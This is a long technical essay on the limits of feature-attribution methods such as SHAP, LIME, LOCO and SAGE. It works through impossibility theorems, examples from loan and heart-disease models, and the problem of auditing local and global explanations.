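A lender could avoid the problem by training a GAM, whose curves describe the model completely. Bordt and von Luxburg compared GAMs without interactions to more complex classifiers on four data sets. The GAMs performed fairly well, although on the more complex data sets some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training records, tended to be less accurate than the GAM despite having very strong interactions. A lender can easily explain its predictions without feature scores, by showing the records it used.

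## What one explanation says about the model near that input

Exact Shapley values can mislead even when a model has only one feature, and so no interactions. A "local" explanation may concern a single prediction, or it may describe how the model behaves around that input. SHAP is local only in the first sense. A borrower therefore can't conclude from a positive score for recently opened accounts that one account fewer would lower the predicted risk.

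### Height and slope

Suppose a model computes $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$ from one feature that follows a standard normal distribution. Its average output is $2-\mathbb{E}[(X-1)^2]=2-2=0$. With a single feature, the SHAP score is the prediction minus this average, so at $x=1$ the score is +2, the highest any input can get. Yet raising $x$ from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 1.

| $x$ | Score | Slope of the model |
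|---|---|---|
| −0.41 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | −1 |
| 2.41 | 0 | −2.8 |

In an additive model, a feature's score is the height of its curve relative to the curve's average, and the height at one point does not determine the slope there. In the table, the inputs 0.5 and 1.5 have the same score but opposite slopes, and the score is zero at the two inputs where the output changes fastest.

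Published papers describe attribution scores in ways that are easy to misread. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses exact interventional scores and explains that "positive attribution means that the feature generally increases the output of the model". This is correct if it means that the patient's value raised the prediction relative to the average, but not if it means that a higher value would give a higher risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a similar reading from a study of cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and others took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

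### A rule that switches between features

A score can also include effects from parts of the model that do not apply to the explained input, as with Huang and Marques-Silva's three-feature classifier. In an example adapted from Amoukou and Brunel, the model returns $X_1$ when $X_6$ is negative and $X_3$ otherwise. The features are independent and have mean zero, and $X_6$ is negative half the time. The explained input has $X_1=X_3=1$ and a negative $X_6$, so the output is 1 and comes entirely from $X_1$.

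| Features present | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| $X_1$ | 0.5 |
| $X_3$ | 0.5 |
| $X_6$ | 0 |
| $X_1,X_3$ | 1 |
| $X_1,X_6$ | 1 |
| $X_3,X_6$ | 0 |
| all | 1 |

$X_1$ adds 0.5 if it joins before $X_6$ and 1 if it joins after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so $X_1$'s score is the average, 0.75. $X_3$ adds 0.5 if it joins before $X_6$ and nothing if it joins after, so its score is 0.25. The contributions of the switch, $X_6$, cancel out, so its score is 0.

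The zero for $X_6$ is defensible, because flipping the switch would leave the output at 1. But the 0.25 for $X_3$ does not describe the model near this input, where changing $X_3$ alone by any amount has no effect. If $X_3$ were 10 instead of 1, the output would still be 1, but the unused $X_3$ would rank first with a score of 2.5, compared with 0.75 for $X_1$ and −2.25 for $X_6$.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general formula for models that divide the input space into boxes and apply a different linear function in each. It assumes independent features. For a feature $l$ that does not determine the border of any box, the formula reduces to

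$$\phi_l=(x_l-\mu_l)\sum_k q_k\,a_{l,k}.$$

Here $\mu_l$ is the feature's average and $a_{l,k}$ is its coefficient in box $k$. The weight $q_k$ is the probability that a record falls in box $k$ when feature $l$ and those before it are fixed at the input's values and the rest vary, averaged over all feature orders. The weights add up to 1. In the example they are 0.75 for the input's own box and 0.25 for the other, so a quarter of each score's weight goes to a formula that the model did not apply to this input. Features that determine borders get a further term for how their value changes the probability of falling in each box.

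Amoukou and Brunel conclude that SHAP can give a nonzero value to a feature that is irrelevant both locally and globally. By "globally irrelevant" they mean only that the feature sets no border, which is true of $X_3$ even though the model uses it for half of all inputs. Their conclusion is consistent with the dummy axiom, because a feature that sets no border and has no coefficient in any box still gets a value of zero.

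Amoukou and Brunel also tested a model with six features spread evenly between −1 and 1. It returns $X_1+X_2$ when $X_6$ is zero or below, and $X_3+X_4$ otherwise. Leaving out $X_6$, they checked whether each method's two top-ranked features were the two the model had used. SHAP's picks were right 41% of the time and LIME's 53%, while random picks from the five features would be right 40% of the time. Exact SHAP scores should do much better. They equal 0.75 times the feature's value for the two features in use and 0.25 times its value for the two in the unused sum, so the features in use should take about 80% of the top two places. Much of SHAP's poor result must therefore have another cause, perhaps how Amoukou and Brunel estimated the scores.

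Their own method, R-LOCO, was right 97% of the time. It trains one model with all the features and another without each feature in turn, then records how much worse each data point's prediction becomes when a feature is missing. It groups the points for which the same features matter and reports each group's averages. These averages describe a group instead of a single input, and their accuracy depends on the grouping. If a model returns $X_2$ when $X_1$ is positive and $-X_2$ when it is negative, the standard version cannot separate the two cases because it squares the differences, which removes their sign.

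In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) found that distant parts of a model affect SHAP scores in trained neural networks too. They simulated three groups of patients. In one data set, every patient's outcome was $X_1+0.2X_2$. In the other, group C followed $X_1-0.05X_1X_2$. They trained a network on each data set and explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, which had the same formula in both data sets. The SHAP score of $X_2$ was positive for the first network and negative for the second, while LIME's scores were much more consistent. The result was similar when they explained the exact formulas instead of the networks, so training error was not the cause.

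Their remedy, VARSHAP, fills in absent features with random values close to the explained input and measures how much fixing each feature reduces the variance of the output. This keeps distant patients out of the explanation. But a linear coefficient of 3 gets the same score as one of −3, so the score does not show whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. The user must also choose how widely the random values spread, as with LIME's bandwidth.

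### An impossibility theorem

A more careful reader might hope to recover the model's local behaviour by combining the scores in some cleverer way. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee this under four conditions:

1. The method satisfies completeness, so the scores add up to the prediction minus the average over the background data.
2. The method is *linear*. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.
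3. In some of the background data, the feature in question has a value outside the neighbourhood of interest.
4. The class of possible models is rich. Whatever local behaviour someone wants to detect, the class includes models that behave that way inside the neighbourhood and follow straight-line pieces outside it.

Interventional SHAP meets the first two conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages a model's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the input being explained. The third condition holds for almost any data set. The fourth does not hold for linear models, but it does for neural networks of reasonable size built from ReLU units, which return zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

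Suppose someone uses the scores to test whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases within the neighbourhood. The test's *specificity* is the probability that it correctly answers "rises" for the rising model on which it does worst. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it correctly answers "falls" for the falling model on which it does worst. By the theorem, specificity is at most 1 minus sensitivity. A person who ignores the scores and answers "falls" at random 30% of the time reaches this limit, with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3.

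The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same scores. For example, suppose one feature's background data is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the explained input is 0, with a neighbourhood from −0.2 to 0.2. Inside this neighbourhood, model A returns $x$ and model B returns $-x$. To the left, each model keeps the value it had at −0.2. To the right, both fall from their values at 0.2 with a slope of −6.25. Both models predict 0 at the input and have an average output of −1, so both scores are +1, but a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's.

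Changing the slope on the right can produce any other score. With a slope of zero, both models level off outside the neighbourhood and both score 0. Neither model is ever steeper than 1, so knowing that a model is not very steep does not remove the ambiguity. By linearity, the argument extends to models with many features, because the same two curves can describe one feature's term in a sum.

The "no free lunch" theorem of Han and colleagues guarantees only that a linear explanation fits badly in some neighbourhood, which may be far from the input. Bilodeau and colleagues' result applies to the neighbourhood of the explained input. Their result doesn't cover gradients, because gradients are not complete. In this example, the gradient at the input is correctly 1 for model A and −1 for model B. But a gradient doesn't show how far from the input it stays accurate.

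### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often the scores mislead, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a very simple class of models, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $n$ is fixed and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain the input $x=1$ using background data for which the average of $X^n$ is between 0.5 and 1. (Their proof also assumes that the average of $X$ is zero.) The score and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of these models.

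For example, suppose $n=2$, $a=1$ and $X^2$ averages 0.75, so that the model is $x^2-x$. Its output at 1 is 0 and its average output is 0.75, so the score is −0.75, although the slope there is +1. With these background data, the score has the wrong sign whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

A 31% error rate is better than a coin toss, but someone could match it without looking at the scores by answering "falls" every time. The score is negative unless $a$ exceeds 4, which happens about three times in 100,000, so its sign is almost always the same. A reader who knows the form of the model, however, can recover the slope exactly. The score equals $0.25a-1$, so a score of −0.75 implies that $a=1$ and the slope is $2a-1=1$. This result is therefore evidence against reading the sign alone, but not against using a score together with knowledge of the model.

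### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight real data sets, five of them tables (on wines, credit approvals, chess endings, bacterial proteins and shellfish) and three of them image collections. They trained ten networks on each data set from different random starting points and explained each network's outputs for 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time over 20 evenly spaced values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs.

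The researchers set two tasks that used the scores. The first, which they call recourse, was to determine whether raising a feature would give a higher average output than lowering it. The second was to determine whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They counted the answer as "yes" when the score, or its size in the second task, exceeded a threshold, and they tried 40 thresholds.

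| Method | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | close to guessing in almost all tests | close to guessing |
| Integrated Gradients | often close to guessing, depending on the baseline | close to guessing |
| Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME | much better than guessing in some tests | close to guessing |

The recourse test is stricter on SHAP than it appears, because it treats a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, and that reading fails even for a linear model. In the earlier example, where each recently opened account adds 0.02 to the risk and the average is two, a borrower who has opened one gets a score of −0.02, even though opening another would raise the risk. Dividing the score by the distance from the average would recover the coefficient, but the test did not make this correction. The experiments show that a common reading of SHAP fails for trained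 networks, but only the theorem supports the stronger claim that no reading is guaranteed to work.

LIME's better results may not carry over to its default version for tables. The researchers used a version that adds normally distributed noise to the input and fits a linear model to the actual feature values, while the default sorts values into bins and samples much more widely.

### What an explanation rules out

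Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether the scores rule out anything about the model's other predictions. They begin with what the recipient already knows, such as that the model is a decision tree. Many trees would give the borrower the same prediction, but only some of these would also give the same SHAP scores. An explanation is *informative* if the scores narrow the predictions the model could make on other inputs. More precisely, for every sufficiently large sample size, there must be a positive probability of drawing a sample on which the scores exclude some set of outputs that the known prediction allows.

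Suppose the borrower knows that the model makes a single split and outputs a risk between 0 and 1. The predicted risk is 0.9, and the scores are 0.3 for recent accounts and zero for everything else. The score of 0.3 is the share of applicants on the other side of the split multiplied by the difference between the two outputs. That difference is at most 0.9, so at least a third of applicants must be on the other side, where the predicted risk is lower. The prediction alone would not rule out a model that gives everyone a risk of 0.9.

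If the tree can have any depth, such conclusions about other applicants are no longer possible. The borrower's interventional scores depend on the average output and on the model's outputs for records that share at least one exact value with the borrower. When the features are continuous, a random sample of other applicants almost never contains such a record. A deep enough tree can place each sampled applicant in a leaf so small that it contains none of the records the scores depend on. The tree can then assign these applicants any predictions and change its outputs elsewhere to keep the average the same.

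Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth but informative when the depth has a known limit. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so if a sample needs a different prediction in every leaf, the tree has no spare leaves for adjusting the SHAP scores.

The negative result also covers additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. SHAP recovers the relative height of each curve exactly at the explained value, but these curves can jump anywhere, so the height right next to that value may be completely different.

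This definition of "informative" is strict in that it counts only what the scores rule out with certainty. By completeness, the prediction and the scores together determine the average output. For the Lending Club borrower, a prediction of 0.28 and exact scores that add up to 0.14 imply an average risk of 0.14. Most people would call that information, and it makes some outcomes in a large random sample very unlikely. But it rules out no outcome in a finite sample, so a tree of unlimited depth could still produce any of them. Günther and colleagues suggest that future work could study what explanations make improbable.

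The definition is also lenient, because even a tiny restriction makes an explanation informative. A collection of 100 trees, each of depth 6, is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 600. SHAP is therefore informative for such collections, but the proof may rely on a sample of about $2^{600}$ inputs to reveal the restriction. A borrower who knows the depth and number of the lender's trees may still learn almost nothing about nearby applications from an explanation.

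Background knowledge also has to cover inputs that cannot occur. Günther and colleagues consider models that are constant on each cell of a grid. SHAP is informative for these models if the data cover the whole grid. But if two features are always equal, so all the data lie on the diagonal, SHAP becomes uninformative for the models in this class whose average output is zero. Changing a model's outputs off the diagonal, where no real input falls, can then produce any desired SHAP scores.

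### Worst cases and trained models

The usual objection is that training does not produce the strange models used in these proofs. A lender's model may be capable of sharp jumps between neighbouring applicants without making any. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a regression model with two continuous features and misleading SHAP scores, and cites work that finds similar problems in differentiable models, so the problem is not confined to classifiers with discrete inputs. But the regression model was built to have exactly the coalition values that produce misleading scores, so it does not show how often training produces such a model.

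The networks trained by Bilodeau's and Gajewski's groups are better evidence on that point, though they are mostly small and do not establish an error rate for, say, credit models. Günther and colleagues accept that local explanations can still be a useful heuristic for debugging or exploring data, where an occasional mistake does little harm. An engineer can check a misleading hint against the model, but a patient or a borrower usually cannot, so an explanation given to them needs some evidence that the model behaves simply around their case.

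Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that whoever provides an explanation should also provide this evidence. In their example, a model predicts heart disease, and a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP score of −0.22. Patients aged 53 have scores around zero, so a doctor might conclude that the predicted risk would rise if the patient were older. For one patient and the 50 most similar ones, the SHAP scores for age rose with age, but when the researchers increased only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell. Changing age can also change the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, which a plot of the scores for age does not show.

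Their first remedy is to report how stable the scores are. If no score changes by more than a stated tolerance anywhere in a region around the patient, then by completeness the prediction cannot change by more than the sum of the tolerances. With five features and a tolerance of 0.01 for each, every prediction in the region is within 0.05 of the patient's. The researchers prove that SHAP scores with such a guarantee are informative if the tolerances are small enough and the region has a positive probability of containing data. However, checking 50 similar patients cannot establish the guarantee, because it has to hold for every possible input in the region.

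The second remedy is to check whether the model is nearly additive in the region. If each feature's score depends almost entirely on that feature's own value, the prediction is close to a sum of separate curves, one per feature, and the scores trace those curves. With $d$ features, if the other features account for a variance of at most $\varepsilon$ in each score, an additive model fits the predictions with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. For five features and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. The researchers vary each patient's age directly and, on the card, plot the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction as an envelope around the SHAP curve. When the envelope is wide, the doctor knows not to read the curve as the effect of age.

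### Querying the model directly

Changing the age and rerunning the model gives the envelope, which answers the doctor's question without SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach whenever someone can state precisely what they want to know. In the loan example, the lender can rerun the model on the borrower's record with one fewer recent account and see whether the decision changes.

For questions about one feature at a time, trying different values of that feature also takes less computation than SHAP. Trying 20 values for each of the loan model's five features takes 100 predictions, while computing exact interventional SHAP scores with 100 background records takes about 3,100. In Bilodeau and colleagues' tests on tables, each SHAP explanation used 100 background records and 500 sampled coalitions, or about 50,000 predictions, while finding the correct answer for each feature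 took 20.

Checking a finite number of values can miss a narrow spike between them, so a guarantee requires a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether changing the feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five randomly chosen values have about a 92% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms if the feature has no effect. The number of predictions needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so reaching 90% for ten features that vary together takes about 20,000 predictions. Searching all combinations of pixels in an image is therefore impossible, and researchers have to decide in advance which changes to try.

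Direct queries also require access to the model, which borrowers seldom have, so the lender would have to run the queries or let borrowers run them. The result depends on what else changes along with the feature. A borrower who waits two years for recent accounts to age will also be two years older and may have a different income. To predict what the model will decide then, the lender has to change all three in the record.

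## From single predictions to the whole model

A lender deciding which data to collect, or a regulator looking for discrimination, needs to know how a model treats everyone. The usual shortcut is to explain many predictions and combine the scores. With SHAP, analysts usually report the *mean absolute SHAP value*, the average size of a feature's score over the data, ignoring its sign.

### What an average hides

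Suppose half of all applicants are new customers, and half of each group want a long loan. Model A predicts a risk of 0.5 for new customers with long loans and returning customers with short ones, and 0.1 for everyone else. Model B predicts 0.4 for every long loan and 0.2 for every short one. The exact SHAP scores for loan length are:

| Applicants | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| New, long loan | +0.10 | +0.10 |
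| New, short loan | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Returning, long loan | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Returning, short loan | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Mean score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute score | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In Model A, the scores for long loans have opposite signs in the two groups and cancel. But the mean score is also zero in Model B, where long loans are riskier for everyone. If the features are independent, or the scores are conditional, every coalition's value averages to the mean prediction, so each feature's mean score over the data must be zero.

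Taking absolute values avoids the cancellation but loses the direction, so the mean absolute score doesn't show that the effect of a long loan reverses between groups in Model A. It doesn't show the size of the effect either. Switching from a short loan to a long one changes the predicted risk by 0.4 in Model A and by 0.2 in Model B, but both models have a mean absolute score of 0.10 because half the credit for the interaction in Model A goes to customer type.

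*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that a single number also combines the size of an effect with how many people it affects. Suppose a past bankruptcy adds 0.50 to the predicted risk and 2% of applicants have one, while renting adds 0.04 and half of applicants rent. In an additive model, both features have a mean absolute score of about 0.02. The paper instead proposes the *summary plot*, which shows each person's score as a dot coloured by the feature's value. The bankruptcies would appear as a few dots far to one side. For Model A, long and short loans would each appear on both sides of zero, so a reader would see that the direction of the effect varies, but not that customer type is the reason.

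Ribeiro and colleagues instead use SP-LIME, which selects a small set of cases for a person to read, chosen so that their explanations represent the model without repeating each other. This is a good way to find faults. For example, in a medical data set they mention, the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis, and one faithful explanation that lists the ID is enough to expose the problem. But finding no faults this way is weak evidence that there are none, since the model may behave differently on the cases nobody read.

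### Dropping a feature with a small average

Analysts often take a small average score to mean that the model hardly depends on the feature. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this inference can be wrong even when the interventional score is exactly zero for every person in the data. They used a linear program to find counterexamples, including one on a nine-cell grid with only four cells occupied. The table gives a model's predicted risk on a similar grid, which can be worked out by hand. Combinations in brackets never occur, and the other four are equally common.

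| | Low debt | Medium debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | (0.2) | 0.6 | (0.2) |
| Medium income | 0.5 | (0.5) | 0.5 |
| High income | (0.8) | 0.4 | (0.8) |

The average prediction is 0.5. For an applicant with low income and medium debt, if the program adds income first, it combines low income with other applicants' debts, half of which are medium, and the average falls to 0.4. If it adds debt first, the average stays at 0.5, and adding income then raises it to 0.6. Income's two contributions, −0.1 and +0.1, average to zero. Income also scores zero for the other three kinds of applicant, so its mean absolute score is zero. Yet two real applicants who differ only in income get predictions of 0.6 and 0.4. The scores attribute that difference to debt, at +0.1 and −0.1, although both applicants have the same debt.

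The cancellation depends on the model's outputs for applicants who don't exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose shuffling each column of the data separately, which produces the missing combinations, then averaging the scores computed on the shuffled records. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled records fall in the corners of the grid, where income's score is 0.2 in absolute value, so its average rises from 0 to 0.05. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's score is zero on every combination that the features' separate ranges allow, the model does not depend on that feature for any of those combinations.

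They also bound the error when the average is small but not zero. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1 and the average over the shuffled distribution is at most $\epsilon$, some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$. A version of this bound holds for KernelSHAP's own output, with an extra term for how far that output is from its large-sample limit. This version holds even if KernelSHAP's output is not close to the true Shapley values.

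The factor $d^2$ makes the bound grow quickly with the number of features. For the loan model's five features, an average of 0.0001 guarantees a root-mean-square error below 0.05, but with 20 features the same guarantee needs an average of about 0.000006. An average of 0.001 with 20 features gives a bound of 0.4, which is useless because always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25. The bound also applies to error on the shuffled records. When features are strongly dependent, real applicants may make up a tiny share of these records, and the error on real applicants could be much larger.

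Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend averaged SHAP scores as a first choice for removing features, and say better methods exist. Their result is meant to correct a practice that is already common in science. The harm so far may be modest, because researchers in the papers they collected mostly used the averages to choose features for further study and were cautious about deleting any.

### Checking explanations from outside

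When a lender reports average scores or a handful of representative cases, outsiders also have to trust that it computed them honestly. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many explained decisions outsiders would need to see to check this. These outsiders, such as a group of rejected borrowers who pool their letters, see each applicant's record, the decision and the explanation, but cannot query the model.

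In this framework, an explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple classifier that is supposed to agree with the model inside that region. To test an explanation, the auditor finds other applicants in the same region and counts how often the simple classifier disagrees with the model's decision. The auditor's goal is to estimate the share of all explanations with an error rate above some threshold.

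The number of decisions needed for an audit grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of applicants in the smallest region. If a region holds one applicant in 10,000, then 10,000 decisions will include about one person who can test it. Combining weak evidence from many thinly populated regions does not always help, because Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models for which a few points per region carry no information. With too little data, every auditing method has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some model and explainer, even if each explanation is just a box in which everyone supposedly gets the same decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that succeeds when the regions are large enough.

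Useful regions may have to be very small. In one constructed example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the inner and outer spheres to another. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball around it either gets at least a sixth of the region wrong or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. That limit is one record in 81 with five features, and about one in 1.2 billion with 20. Real data need not be this difficult, but choosing LIME's bandwidth involves the same trade-off. An explanation over a wide neighbourhood is easy to test but fits badly, while one over a narrow neighbourhood may fit well but have no records to test it on.

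SHAP falls outside this analysis because its scores don't come with a region. One simple check is whether a borrower's prediction minus the sum of the scores equals the same average prediction for every borrower, as completeness requires. But a lender who invents scores can easily make them pass.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. An auditor who can query it could generate test cases inside a region, even if few real applicants fall there. The auditor could use about 740 queries to estimate one explanation's error rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Someone would still have to decide which invented applicants are realistic.

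### Any finite number of explanations

Even a large number of accurate explanations may not show what a model does on other inputs. An explanation is informative if it rules out some predictions on other inputs, and Günther and colleagues extend their result on informative explanations from one explanation to any finite number. If a person knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, a thousand predictions with their exact SHAP scores rule out no more predictions for a random sample of other applicants than the thousand predictions alone. The same is true of averages computed from those scores. The argument for a single explanation also applies to many, because a deep enough tree can satisfy each one separately.

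This is compatible with the guarantee for shuffled data because the KernelSHAP bound contains an error term that depends on the model and can be large for a sufficiently strange tree. Statistical conclusions, which this definition of informative doesn't count, are easier to reach. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen borrowers has a score above 0.05 for address, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of all borrowers do. This is useful to know about the scores, but the income example shows why it doesn't establish whether the model uses address.

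### Measures defined for the whole model

Some measures start from the whole data set instead of averaging local scores. *Shapley effects*, as Amoukou and Brunel describe them, use the Shapley formula with a different value function, the share of the outcome's variance that a coalition explains:

$$v(S)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

Learning another feature can never reduce this share, so no contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel each other out. In the grid example, Shapley effects computed on the model's own output give income 100% and debt 0%, the reverse of the averaged interventional scores. This difference comes from conditioning on real records, since averaged conditional SHAP scores would also give everything to income.

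SAGE, introduced by Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, defines the value of a coalition of features as the reduction in the model's prediction error compared with always predicting the average. A feature's SAGE value equals the average of its SHAP values computed on the error instead of the output. This difference matters when a model has learned noise. Suppose a column that is independent of everything else moves each prediction up or down by 0.1. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.1, which might put it near the top of a ranking, but its SAGE value under squared error is −0.01 because it makes the predictions worse.

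Covert and colleagues tested SAGE by retraining models on thousands of subsets of features and checking whether the summed importance of each subset correlated with the retrained model's performance. The correlation was 0.99 on bank marketing data and 0.96 on German credit data. Permutation tests, which shuffle one column and record the loss of accuracy, did just as well on both, so SAGE added little there. The comparison also left out mean absolute SHAP values, the method SAGE would most often replace. SAGE was more clearly useful for monitoring. When the researchers shifted the coding of the month by one in new data, that feature's SAGE value dropped sharply. Like KernelSHAP, SAGE is defined conditionally, but the program estimates the interventional version.

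The most direct measure is *leave-out importance*, or LOCO (Leave Out COvariates), the increase in prediction error from removing a feature and refitting the model. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) compare LOCO with a global Shapley value based on the same error. They use an outcome equal to $\beta X_1+\gamma(X_2+\dots+X_d)$ plus noise, where each feature has variance 1.

| What the outcome depends on | Features | LOCO of $X_1$ | Shapley value of $X_1$ |
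|---|---|---|---|
| Only $X_1$ | independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
| Only $X_1$ | identical | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ |
| Only the others | independent | 0 | 0 |
| Only the others | identical | 0 | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ |

(The paper prints the last entry as $\gamma^2d^2$, but the variance to be shared is $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$, and $d$ identical features split it equally.) With ten identical features and $\gamma=1$, $X_1$ gets a Shapley value of 8.1 although it isn't in the formula. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values don't remove the effects of correlation, although some researchers had suggested they do. They also conclude that Shapley values require far more computation, because accurate estimates involve refitting the model on a number of subsets that grows with the number of records. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a version of LOCO divided by the part of the feature's variance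 that the other features can't predict. In a linear model this recovers $\beta_j^2$, but for identical features it becomes zero divided by zero.

A LOCO of zero correctly shows that a feature can be dropped, but only if the other features stay. A lender with five features can test each one by training five more models, each without one feature, and measuring how much performance drops. Two copies of the same feature both have a LOCO of zero, but removing both could ruin the model, so the lender has to repeat the test after each removal. Sarpong and Commey, citing other researchers' counterexamples, argue that the Shapley axioms alone don't make a score suitable for selecting features, and that the game has to match the purpose of the selection.

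### Between one prediction and all of them

LOCO gives everyone the same importance scores, which is little use if the model treats groups differently. R-LOCO, the regional method from Amoukou and Brunel, looks for groups within which one set of scores is enough:

1. Train the model with all the features and again without each one, and list for every record how much worse each omission makes the prediction.
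2. Cluster the records by these lists, not by their original feature values.
3. Assign a new input to the cluster whose members have the most similar feature values.
4. Report the cluster's average for each feature as the explanation.

The earlier model switches from $X_1+X_2$ to $X_3+X_4$ when $X_6$ rises above zero. For exact models and squared error, the average list in the first region is 1/3 for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_6$ and zero for the rest, while in the second region $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_6$ get 1/3 instead. The lists therefore distinguish the regions by the features the model uses in each. Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one region, its scores don't depend on the formula used in the other, at least for features that don't define the border between regions. If some records are in the wrong cluster, the other formula's influence on the scores grows with their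 share.

R-LOCO was tested on this model and two harder ones, one with curved terms and one with products of features. The table shows how many of each method's top-ranked features the model had used for the input, excluding the features that act as switches. The last row shows the expected result for random ranking.

| Method | Switching sum | Curved terms | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO, true regions supplied | 100% | 100% | 94% |
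| R-LOCO, default clustering | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, clustering by feature values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| R-LOCO, tree-based clustering | 90% | 73% | 50% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| Random ranking | 40% | 33% | 50% |

Nearly all of R-LOCO's errors come from the clustering. On the model with products, which has four regions, the default version is only moderately better than chance, and the tree-based version is no better. The number of clusters mattered less. With another clustering algorithm set to between 2 and 20 clusters, the results ranged from 83% to 96% for curved terms and from 57% to 64% for products. Users can't compare their clusters with the true regions, but they can check how much the lists vary within each cluster. On the switching sum, this variance averaged 0.002 for the default version and 0.012 when clustering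 by feature values. Low variance doesn't prove that a grouping is good, because two rules that differ only in sign can produce identical lists. Adding the signed change in the prediction to each list fixes that case.

R-LOCO needs only recorded inputs and predictions, so outsiders who can't query a lender's model could use it. But they would be explaining models they had trained to imitate the lender's, and Rudin objects that an imitation may reach the same predictions through different features.

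On two real data sets, about diabetes and Californian housing, Amoukou and Brunel set each method's top-ranked features to zero and measured how much accuracy fell. On the diabetes data, it fell most with R-LOCO's choices. The same was true of the top three features on the housing data, but beyond those, another regional method, FDT, was slightly ahead. Clustering the SHAP scores and averaging within clusters did no better than ordinary SHAP. The test favours R-LOCO somewhat, since R-LOCO averages loss of accuracy, whereas SHAP scores describe changes in the output whether or not they make it more accurate.

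## Correlated features, retrained models and claims about the data

Measures such as SAGE and LOCO can show which features one trained model relies on, but a doctor or economist usually wants to know which factors matter for the disease or the market. One model's scores are a poor guide to that if other models fit the data equally well and rank the factors differently, which often happens when features are correlated.

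### Equally accurate models

*VAR* (2025) credits the statistician Leo Breiman with first discussing the *Rashomon set*, the set of models that predict about as well as the best one. For example, suppose an outcome is the sum of two features plus noise, so the correct coefficients are both 1. Each feature has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.98. A model with coefficients 1.5 and 0.5 has a mean squared error only 0.25 × 2(1 − 0.98) = 0.01 higher, which is about a quarter of one percent of the variance the two features explain. By its interventional SHAP values, the first feature is three times as important as the second. A model with coefficients 0.5 and 1.5 is equally accurate, but its SHAP values reverse that ranking.

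Training methods differ in how they divide credit between two correlated features. In a boosted ensemble, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so whichever feature supplies the first split gets most of the credit for the signal they share. The lasso tends to keep one feature and drop the other. A random forest trains its trees separately, so the two features' shares even out as the number of trees grows.

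### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful.** If a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete.** The ranking puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of Shapley values.)

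The scores here are global, such as mean absolute SHAP values. The proof uses two features and two models that score them in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to put one feature on top, say the first. If the ranking is stable, that feature stays on top for both models. But one of the models gives the second feature a higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

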